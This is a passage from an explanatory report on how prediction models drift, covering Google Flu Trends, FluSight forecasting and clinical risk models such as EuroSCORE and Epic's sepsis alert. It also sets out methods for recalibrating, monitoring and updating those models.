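Official figures can also make an estimate too low when an epidemic starts unexpectedly. In the week ending 2 May 2009, at the start of the swine flu outbreak, ARGO's estimate was too low because past figures pulled it towards the usual level for spring. ARGO corrected for this the following week by shifting weight from the official figures to the searches, the opposite of what it did in January 2013. In the first week of either event, the available data were not enough to determine which shift was right.

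### Search data in current flu forecasting

Most of this work has since moved from ILI to hospital admissions due to influenza. In FluSight, CDC's annual forecasting challenge, participants predicted ILI when it began in 2013 and now predict weekly admissions. These are laboratory-confirmed, so other viruses matter less than they did for ILI.

Djorno and colleagues tested whether Google Trends still helps forecast flu hospital admissions. They made one-week-ahead forecasts from October 2022 to April 2024, using a standard time-series model fitted to the latest 104 weeks. Adding raw search data to the model raised the mean squared error by 54% nationally and 22% across the states, while adding cleaned data lowered it by 58% and 24%.

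The cleaning has three steps. The first groups rare queries whose volumes rise and fall together and retrieves their combined volume from Google Trends, which is more likely to exceed the privacy threshold. In Tennessee, the volumes for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were zero in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks, but their combined volume was zero in only 40%. The second step smooths noise using past data only, and the third removes long-term trends.

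Most of the national improvement came from grouping, which alone made the error 49% lower than without search data. Adding smoothing increased the reduction to 55%, and also removing trends increased it to 58%. Smoothing mattered more at the state level, where it increased the reduction from 10% to 21%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by raw data. The forecasting model could include up to 35 search series with no penalty on their coefficients, so noisy series could easily lead it to overfit. A model such as ARGO would have dropped many of them. The 58% national improvement is also uncertain. Over 80 weeks, one statistical test found no significant difference between the forecasts with and without cleaned data (p = 0.37), while another found a marginally significant one (p = 0.044). Squared error gives most weight to the largest misses, so the gain may come from a few weeks.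 This comparison was also retrospective.

FluSight offers stronger evidence about forecasting methods because teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. About 30 teams took part each week in 2025–26, according to CDC. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored that season's forecasts against final data and compared them with a baseline forecast the agency had issued each week. The forecasts' stated ranges contained the true value least often on 30 December 2023, when hospital admissions peaked.

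Some of the best recent entries appear not to use search data. Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Santillana, describe one in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*. It came fourth in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24, and the data sources they list are all from health surveillance. Because few seasons of hospital data existed, they used ILI figures to estimate admissions for ten earlier seasons.

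Meyer and colleagues' entry also updated itself each week, weighting its component models by their errors over the previous six weeks. In 2022–23 it also added 10% of the last week's error to the new forecast, but they dropped this correction the following season. A correction that small avoids overreacting to noise but does little about lasting bias. If the components were always one point too high, the corrected forecast would settle at 0.91 points too high.

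One good season is weak evidence for any method. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, a model that ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 on both main measures of absolute error. In 2024–25 it ranked first of 36 on the same measures, after changes to its algorithm and training data. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no type of model was consistently best, while CDC's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part longer also tended to be more accurate.

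Entering the same model with and without search data would test their contribution better than these rankings do, because the ranked entries differ in many other ways. Popular Science's *We're finally figuring out how to forecast the flu* describes a close case: the forecaster Osthus won with a model that used no search data and came second with one that did. Google has returned to flu forecasting, and a model under its name appears in the February 2026 forecasts from CDC (2026), but the chart doesn't list the models' inputs.

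## How clinical prediction models drift

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of an event, such as death after an operation, from facts about a patient, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. Many of these models are logistic regressions, which are similar to GFT's formula. Hospitals often use them for years without rechecking them, and the models tend to drift as GFT did, towards estimates that are too high.

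Errors in clinical models are harder to see than GFT's because the models predict probabilities, while each patient either has the event or doesn't. If a model gives a patient a 5% risk of dying and she survives, nobody can tell from her case whether 5% was right. That can only be checked across a group, where about 50 of every 1,000 patients given a 5% risk would die if the predictions were accurate.

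### Measuring calibration when the outcome is yes or no

Suppose only 30 of those 1,000 patients die. The simplest measure of calibration, the observed-to-expected ratio, is the 30 actual deaths divided by the 50 the model predicted, or 0.6. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk. GFT comparisons usually divide its estimate by the CDC's figure, so GFT's ratio of 2.3 in the week of 13 January 2013 corresponds to an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.43.

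The calibration intercept, also known as calibration-in-the-large, measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, calculate it by fitting

logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + logit(p)

where p is the predicted risk and Y is 1 if the event happens. The intercept a is zero for a model with the right overall level and negative for one that overestimates. In the example it is −0.53. Since e^−0.53 is 0.59, the true odds of death are 59% of the predicted odds.

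The calibration slope, b, comes from a second regression that lets the predictions stretch or shrink:

logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + b · logit(p)

The review *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event 75% of the time, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1, even though every prediction is off by 15 percentage points.

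This slope comes from regressing outcomes on predictions. Olson and colleagues instead regressed GFT's estimates on the official figures and found a slope of 1.91, so in their analysis a slope above 1 meant overestimation. The slopes of the two regressions multiply to R², which was 0.90, so regressing the official figures on GFT's estimates would have given a slope of about 0.47. That regression would have the same direction as the clinical one, but would use percentage points instead of log-odds.

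The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which medical papers also call the c-statistic, measures discrimination. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the predictions matters, so doubling every patient's predicted odds leaves the AUC unchanged.

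### Good rankings, wrong risks

Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay. They used common regression and machine-learning methods to fit seven models to admissions from 2003 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested each model on the next nine years of admissions. They built the models for the study, so doctors' reactions to the predictions can't have caused the drift.

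All seven models kept their discrimination, with an AUC of about 0.75, but overpredicted the risk of kidney injury. The share of admissions with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the study period, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have been 24% too high by the end. Patients also got older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Injuries became rarer even though patients looked less healthy, so the risk for a patient with given characteristics had probably fallen, which is concept drift.

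The regression models' overprediction grew over the years, while the random forest and the neural network continued to overpredict only slightly. In the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also studied models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Among these, a logistic regression with a penalty on squared coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so the difference in drift was not simply between regression and machine learning.

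EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations performed in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

The predictions rose because the patients had changed. Their mean age increased from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and the share of operations that were coronary bypasses alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. Deaths fell by about a third, though they would have increased along with the predictions if the old relation had held. The ratio of observed to expected deaths dropped from about 0.75 to 0.37, so patients with a given predicted risk were, on average, about half as likely to die at the end of the decade as at the beginning. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

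*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) tracks a model of severe tooth loss in a large American health survey. The researchers built the model on 2016 data and left it unchanged. By 2024 its AUC had fallen from 0.864 to 0.850, a change few people would act on, but its observed-to-expected ratio had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

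Drift can also be sudden. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off following reports from nurses that there were too many.

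*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

Part of this increase came from a fall in the number of patients, which dropped by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, after hospitals cancelled routine surgery. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the 953 daily alerts from before the pandemic would have been only 14% of the smaller total. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, and two weeks later it was above 1,500.

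The two published accounts differ on whether the model had drifted. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these writers chaired the committee that switched the model off. Their explanation is plausible, because a fever on a ward full of COVID-19 patients is weaker evidence of bacterial infection than a fever was the year before the pandemic.

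Wong, Cao and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the letter, are more cautious. They didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average, so more of them may have needed an alert. COVID-19 can itself cause organ failure that meets the usual definition of sepsis. An alert for such a patient would have been correct, though the hospital's response, designed for bacterial infections, might have been the wrong treatment.

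The alert counts therefore show a much heavier burden on nurses, but they do not establish concept drift. To establish drift, the researchers would have had to compare the share of correct alerts before and after March 2020. Google's spike detectors, which only counted searches, had the same limitation.

### Drift or a poor fit from the start

The Epic model had performed badly at Michigan before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

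The earlier test rules out COVID-19 as the cause of the model's AUC of 0.63, though the hospital might well have blamed the pandemic if it had first tested the model in May 2020. Some of the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's came from their different definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help much.

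Differences between hospitals can be as large as those between years. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the original Epic model and its 2022 successor at four health systems, on 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It uses the same fixed coefficients everywhere, so the passage of time can't explain why it did much better in one place than in another.

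Each of the four systems had fitted the second version to its own past patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a threshold taken from another hospital could be badly wrong from the first day. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The data come from the months just after each system introduced the new version, so they provide a baseline for measuring drift but no evidence that it occurred. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

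A model has drifted only if it once worked better in the same place, and an operator can know this only if someone measured its accuracy there early on. GFT drifted by that standard, because the model that overestimated flu in 2012–13 had been reasonably accurate in the two seasons after its release.

Van Dijk and colleagues tested EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE, on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019, beginning the year after its publication. It overestimated deaths in every three-month period, with observed-to-expected ratios between 0.50 and 0.95, but its performance didn't change much over the seven years. The model seems to have been poorly calibrated for Dutch patients from the start, rather than to have drifted. One Dutch hospital had earlier found that it underestimated deaths, so even a model calibrated to the national average might not suit every hospital.

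The tooth-loss model overestimated tooth loss in later years of its own survey but underestimated it in a second national survey, where the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.35. Its AUC in the second survey was 0.868, slightly higher than on the data used to develop it.

### What changes in a hospital

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), a study of a model used across the US veterans' health system, attributes drift primarily to changes in patients' characteristics and in how common the outcome is. These changes have several more specific causes, which call for different responses.

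A change in the mix of patients, a form of covariate shift, need not harm a model if its formula still works for the new mix. In the Dutch data, the share of operations planned in advance fell from 75% to 54%, with little effect on EuroSCORE II's performance. The model includes urgency as an input, so it could predict a higher risk for urgent cases.

Most clinical prediction models only approximate the relation between their inputs and the outcome. A straight line fitted to a curved relation overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others, and these errors cancel out only when the mix of patients is like the one in the training data. A random forest can fit a curve that a simple regression misses, which may be why changes in patient mix affected some of Davis's mortality models more than others.

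When treatment improves, the same patient faces a lower risk, and a model fitted to earlier outcomes overestimates it. Safer heart surgery is probably why the EuroSCORE came to overestimate risk. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues cite a similar finding for models of cardiovascular disease, which became miscalibrated largely because more people were taking cholesterol-lowering statins. Medical progress generally makes bad outcomes rarer, which helps explain why old clinical models so often overestimate risk.

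**Coding and record systems.** A hospital can change how it records a patient's condition even when the condition stays the same. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next edition of the standard diagnosis codes. According to the same supplement, an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults found that one in six diagnostic categories immediately became at least 20% more or less common.

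In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues measured how the switch could affect a sepsis model. They didn't have Epic's model, so they built imitations from its published list of inputs, using records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained the models on data from 2008–10 and tested them on later years, with and without the inputs derived from diagnosis codes.

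| AUC of the imitation models | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without them | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with diagnosis codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without them | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

With the codes as inputs, the neural network did barely better than guessing, because it had been trained only on ICD-9 codes and could not use the new ones. Even when the researchers trained and tested the network on all years mixed together, adding the codes raised its AUC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

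The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the coding change can't explain its decline. The neural network's collapse shows what a coding change can do, but it is poor evidence of how much Epic's model deteriorated, because Epic's original model was a logistic regression.

These are also the only models discussed here whose discrimination clearly fell over time. A coding change removes information about individual patients, so the model ranks their risk less accurately. Better treatment lowers the risk of most patients together and leaves their order largely intact. An operator who sees the AUC drop suddenly should therefore check the data feed first.

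New software can have the same effect as new codes. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data-management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements differently. The model worked again once researchers adapted its inputs. New laboratory tests are harder to adapt to. A positive result on older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, almost always meant a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in other conditions.

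Clinical prediction models can drift when doctors change their behaviour, because medical records contain doctors' decisions as well as patients' symptoms. Finlayson and colleagues cite research which found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more useful to a model than the result. A doctor who orders a test at three in the morning is probably worried. If the hospital makes the test routine, an order no longer suggests worry, and a model that relied on it may rate too many patients as high-risk.

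Doctors' decisions can also change the outcome data. Researchers commonly date the onset of sepsis partly from when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. In later years of the Boston records, doctors took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12, though patients may not have become ill any later. Payment rules can change the data too. After US health programmes introduced new billing codes, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell, presumably because hospitals were coding milder cases as sepsis.

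Drift can moderately increase a clinical model's errors. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates this effect for a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–10 and applied to intensive-care patients from 2017–19. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008–10.

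### How the drift compares with GFT's

By the end of its decade in England and Wales, the EuroSCORE was predicting 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred, a larger proportional error than GFT's in its worst week. Its AUC did not reveal the error, just as GFT's correlation with the CDC's figures had stayed high despite its overestimates. Neither measure detects predictions that are too high overall, which was the main effect of improving care on the EuroSCORE and of worried searchers on GFT.

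Several causes of clinical drift also have close counterparts in GFT's case, although for GFT some of them remain possibilities rather than established causes.

| What changes | In clinical models | In GFT |
|---|---|---|
| How a system records events | New diagnosis codes or record software | New search suggestions |
| The people behind the data | Older patients, more urgent operations | An epidemic in a different age group |
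| The behaviour behind the inputs | Tests that become routine | Searches by worried but healthy people |
| How often the outcome follows | Better treatment | Fewer sick people seeing a doctor |
| How people count the outcome | New definitions or billing rules for sepsis | CDC's later change to the definition of ILI |

The most instructive comparison is between changes in record systems and changes in search engines. GFT missed searches that used new wording, much as the Boston neural network missed diagnoses coded in ICD-10. Both models can fail even when the amount of illness stays the same. But hospitals knew about the coding change well in advance, and researchers could remove the codes to measure their effect. Nobody published a similar test of Google's frequent changes to its search engine.

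News coverage can also cause clinical prediction models to drift. After publicity about the actor Angelina Jolie's risk of breast cancer, more people referred themselves for genetic testing. A model that treats a referral as a sign of high risk would then overestimate risk, just as GFT may have overestimated flu when news coverage led healthy people to search for it.

Finlayson and colleagues list GFT as an example under new diseases and other unexpected events because it failed in the 2009 pandemic. That category reasonably fits the original model's underestimates. The long run of overestimates from 2011 belongs under changes in technology or behaviour, and would have been a closer parallel to what happens in hospitals.

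Clinical outcomes can be linked to individual patients, whereas GFT's operator had a single error per place and week and could not tell which searchers had caused it. A hospital can compare predictions with outcomes separately for older patients, urgent operations or a particular ward to find where a model has gone wrong. It also needs to make these comparisons, because predictions that are right on average can be too high for one group and too low for another.

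A heart surgery unit may see only a few deaths a month, so its death rate varies by chance far more than ILINet's national percentage did. Van Dijk and colleagues pooled data from all 16 Dutch heart surgery centres and used three-month periods so that each would include at least 100 deaths, the number they considered necessary for a reliable test. An average centre alone would have needed about four years to record that many. Some outcomes, such as death within a year, also take a long time to observe. Even when each outcome is known within days, a hospital may wait much longer to collect enough of them for a reliable test, whereas GFT's operator could have seen a 60% error within weeks.

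Surgeons and patients use EuroSCORE II to weigh the benefit of an operation against the risk of dying from it, so an overestimate of that risk could lead a patient to refuse surgery that would have helped. When doctors act on a prediction, they may change the outcome, which makes it harder to tell whether the prediction was right.

Miscalibration also distorts comparisons between hospitals, because health services base them on expected deaths. In 2011, a hospital whose patients died at twice the average rate for their predicted risk would have had an observed-to-expected death ratio of 0.74 under the EuroSCORE, and would have seemed to be doing better than expected.

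## How clinical models are monitored and updated

A hospital whose model predicts too many deaths can correct the model in several ways, which differ mainly in how many parameters the hospital must estimate from recent patients' data. Suppose the model is a logistic regression that combines p inputs into Z, each patient's log-odds of death.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
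| Leave alone | Z | 0 |
| Correct the intercept | a + Z | 1 |
| Correct the intercept and slope | a + bZ | 2 |
| Refit with the same inputs | a + Σ bᵢxᵢ | p + 1 |
| Rebuild with new inputs | a new formula | depends on the inputs |

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022), a review of 70 papers, lists recalibration, refitting and adding new inputs as the methods experts commonly recommend. Refitting discards what the original data showed about the relative strength of the inputs. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) warn in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* that a model refitted on a small new sample may predict worse than the old one.

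### Correcting the intercept

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10%, but only 6% of patients have the event. The odds are 0.111 for 10% and 0.064 for 6%. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.574, and the natural logarithm of 0.574 is −0.55. If every patient had a predicted risk of 10%, adding −0.55 to the intercept would lower every prediction to 6%.

Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a predicted risk of 5% and the other 20 have a predicted risk of 30%. The average is still 10%, but shifting the log-odds by −0.55 gives risks of 2.9% and 19.8%, which average 6.3%. Bringing the average down to 6% requires a shift of −0.61. If 90 patients have a predicted risk of 2% and ten have one of 82%, the average is again 10%, but the required shift is −1.31. The same shift in log-odds changes a risk near 50% by many percentage points and a risk near 0% or 100% by very few, so its effect on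 the average depends on how the predictions are spread.

To make a model's average prediction equal the observed rate, a hospital needs each patient's prediction and outcome. It fits a logistic regression with the model's original log-odds as a fixed term, called an offset, and estimates only the intercept.

Differences in overall outcome rates can be a misleading guide to how much a model's intercept needs correcting, as two examples from Vergouwe and colleagues show. One model estimated the chance that a prostate cancer was indolent. In the clinics that supplied its original data, 20% of patients had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of the 278 men in a screening programme. Those rates differ by about 1.4 on the log-odds scale, but the intercept needed a correction of 2.58. In a study of head injuries, deaths rose from 24% in the original data to 34% in the new data, yet the intercept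 needed almost no correction because the model's inputs already accounted for the higher risk.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient change

An operator who compares a refitted model only with the original will refit too often. Even if only the intercept is wrong, the refitted model will fit much better than the original, because refitting also corrects the intercept.

Vergouwe and colleagues' closed testing procedure compares the refitted model with each simpler option in turn:

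1. If the refitted model is not significantly better than the original, leave the original alone.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept correction. If it is not significantly better, correct only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the correction of intercept and slope. If it is not significantly better, make that correction. If it is, refit.

Each comparison uses a likelihood ratio test. The likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the outcomes that occurred, and the test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. The operator compares this statistic with a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of extra quantities the refitted model estimates, which is p + 1 in the first step, p in the second and p − 1 in the third.

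The prostate model had seven coefficients. The test comparing the refitted model with the original gave a statistic of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom, so the original clearly needed updating. The refitted model did not fit significantly better than the intercept correction (7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the intercept correction. Refitting would have reversed the sign of one coefficient and made the predictions too extreme, with an estimated calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients. Refitting on only the first 100 men would have given a slope of 0.76.

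The procedure selects updates by statistical evidence rather than usefulness. In a large sample, the test can detect differences too small to affect anyone's treatment. For a model of serious infection in children with fever, the procedure selected a full refit on 2,019 children, although refitting raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) compared several updating strategies on lung transplant data. All of them did better than never updating the model, but the simpler strategy of recalibrating at every check did at least as well as repeated refitting or closed testing, a procedure that chooses how much of the model to update each time. In 24 quarterly checks, closed testing made no change 12 times, corrected the intercept three times, corrected the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times.

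Updating a model that hasn't drifted can make it worse. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) found that calibration was poorer with updating than without it, presumably because each update added some chance error. When the event rate changed, the calibration intercept of the model without updates moved steadily away from zero.

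### Monitoring calibration with an adaptive window

Updating on a timetable can change a sound model needlessly, or leave a faulty one in use until the next date. VUMC News (2020) describes an alternative from Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a system that compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive. Davis also led the earlier study of drift in kidney-injury models.

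The system maintains a calibration curve, which estimates the actual event rate at each predicted risk, and adjusts it slightly after every patient. The simplest such curve has only an intercept, a, and the adjustment is

a ← a + η(y − P)

where P is the curve's current estimate for the patient, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and η is a small step size. With a step of 0.01 and an estimate of 20%, a rises by 0.008 after an event and falls by 0.002 otherwise. If the true rate is 20%, these changes cancel out on average. If it is 10%, a falls by about 0.001 per patient at first, and the curve moves towards the lower rate. A real calibration curve needs more parameters, because a model can be accurate at low risks and wrong at high ones.

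The gap between the model's prediction and the curve measures the current miscalibration. The system tracks this gap with an adaptive window, much as ADWIN tracks prediction errors, and raises an alarm when recent miscalibration is clearly higher than before. It also identifies a window of recent patients that may be suitable for updating the model. In simulations, most patients in these windows had arrived after the drift began, so an update would have used mainly data from the new conditions.

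An adaptive window was far too slow for GFT, which produced one figure per week, but it can work in a hospital with thousands of outcomes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) used a simpler, fixed-length window for models of 28-day survival among COVID-19 patients in New York City. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time and updated the models when the error passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than their initial versions. However, it took four steps to replace all the patients in the window, and each outcome was known only after 28 days.

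### The case for and against continual updating

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that hospitals could adapt their models whenever new data arrive instead of waiting for evidence of a fault. EuroSCORE II came out about 13 years after the original EuroSCORE, which had long been overestimating deaths by then. Even a new model may be out of date. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model fitted to all the data is calibrated to the middle of that period, two and a half years before its end.

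The operator can update a model continually by treating its old coefficients as prior evidence and combining them with data from each new batch of patients. The operator can also reduce the weight of older data at a fixed rate. For example, if data lose 1% of their weight every week, data from a year ago count 59% as much as today's.

Continual updating makes a model harder to test, because if it changes after every patient, there is only one patient on whom to test each version. Jenkins and colleagues propose prequential testing, in which the operator records each prediction before the outcome is known, scores it against the outcome, and only then updates the model. This evaluates the updating system as a whole but can't show whether the current version is sound, which a doctor using it needs to know.

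Frequent model updates may confuse patients, since someone whose health hasn't changed can receive a different risk estimate the next month. A continually changing model may also be unsuitable for comparing hospitals, which requires a fixed standard. Updates often rely on routine records, which tend to have more errors and gaps than research data. These objections apply most to automatic changes to many coefficients and much less to continual monitoring with occasional intercept corrections, which seems the better default for most hospitals.

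### Updating tests on hospital data

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test model updates triggered by drift. Their neural network predicted every day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

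The drift detector works without outcome data by comparing the distribution of the network's predictions over the latest 14 days with their distribution in older data. In the simulation, an alarm started further training on recent patients, which worked best with the last 60 days of data. Longer training made the network overfit and lose what it had learned from older data. Updates triggered by the detector worked better than updates at fixed intervals.

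The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports that updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving it unchanged. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUC would have to be 0.56 or less, but it was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. The 0.44 figure is probably an error or uses a different scale. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same period they used to measure the improvement, which would exaggerate it.

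Like other tools that monitor inputs, this detector can miss concept drift. It detected no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, which can change what a positive result means.

Two simulations published in 2026 tested regular retraining of models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a fixed model with one retrained weekly. Bed error is the average daily error in the predicted number of beds.

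| | AUC, 2019 | AUC, 2024 | Bed error, 2019 | Bed error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.852 | 0.799 | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Weekly retraining | 0.851 | 0.838 | 2.47 | 1.78 |

The fixed model's bed error nearly quadrupled, while its AUC fell by only 0.053. Over the whole simulation, the bed error was 2.57 with weekly retraining and 2.73 with monthly retraining, a difference that was not statistically significant.

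*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a model fitted to data from 2016–17. Its average AUC over the next six years was higher than in its training data (0.875 against 0.860), but its daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining twice a year raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining four times a year raised it to 0.892. These results suggest that a hospital gains most from updating its model regularly, and little from updating it very often.

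### When a prediction prevents the event

Predicting that a patient will need a bed probably does little to change whether she needs one, but doctors use sepsis and heart-attack models to prevent the events these models predict. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in 2019 that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

Suppose a model assigns a 40% risk to 100 patients and a 5% risk to 900 patients, and both figures would be correct without treatment. The model predicts 85 events in total. Doctors then treat only the 100 high-risk patients.

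| Events prevented among high-risk patients | Events among the 100 | Observed-to-expected ratio, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Half | 20 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Three-quarters | 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Nine-tenths | 4 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

With the most effective treatment, the AUC is worse than random guessing because the high-risk patients have a lower event rate than the low-risk ones. An operator who saw only the last two columns would conclude that the model had failed.

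Refitting a model on data from patients who were treated because of its predictions can harm later patients. Suppose a high-risk group has a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment prevents three-quarters of the events. The refitted model then estimates the group's risk at 10%. If doctors treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 15%, they stop treating this group, and its event rate returns to 40%. The next refit restores the 40% estimate, so treatment of the group stops and starts with successive refits.

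An intercept correction is not safe either. To match the 55 events that now occur, it lowers the predicted risk from 40% to 28% in the high-risk group and from 5% to 3% in the low-risk group, even though nobody treated the low-risk patients and their risk is still 5%.

Family doctors in Scotland can see a score called SPARRA, which estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) notes that doctors may already be acting on the existing version, which complicates introducing a new one. A simulation study summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) found that retrained models did worse than the original in every scenario tested.

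A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After several such deaths, a retrained model gives similar patients no chance, even if better technology could by then save some of them.

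In that case, accuracy would look excellent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no input and a treatment that doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one. If no one received the treatment before and doctors now treat the high-risk group, a fall in the AUC means the model helped, as in the table above, and a rise means it did harm. If everyone received it before, the meanings are reversed.

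"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" argues that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because it has not changed outcomes. This is too strong as a general rule, because a model that lets doctors stop an ineffective treatment spares patients the side effects while leaving the predicted outcome unchanged.

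Clinical models can also drift without such feedback, as the kidney-injury models did when doctors never saw their predictions. A hospital that sees fewer events than its model predicted therefore has to work out whether treatment in general has improved, the model's alerts prevented the events, or both.

### Remedies and their costs

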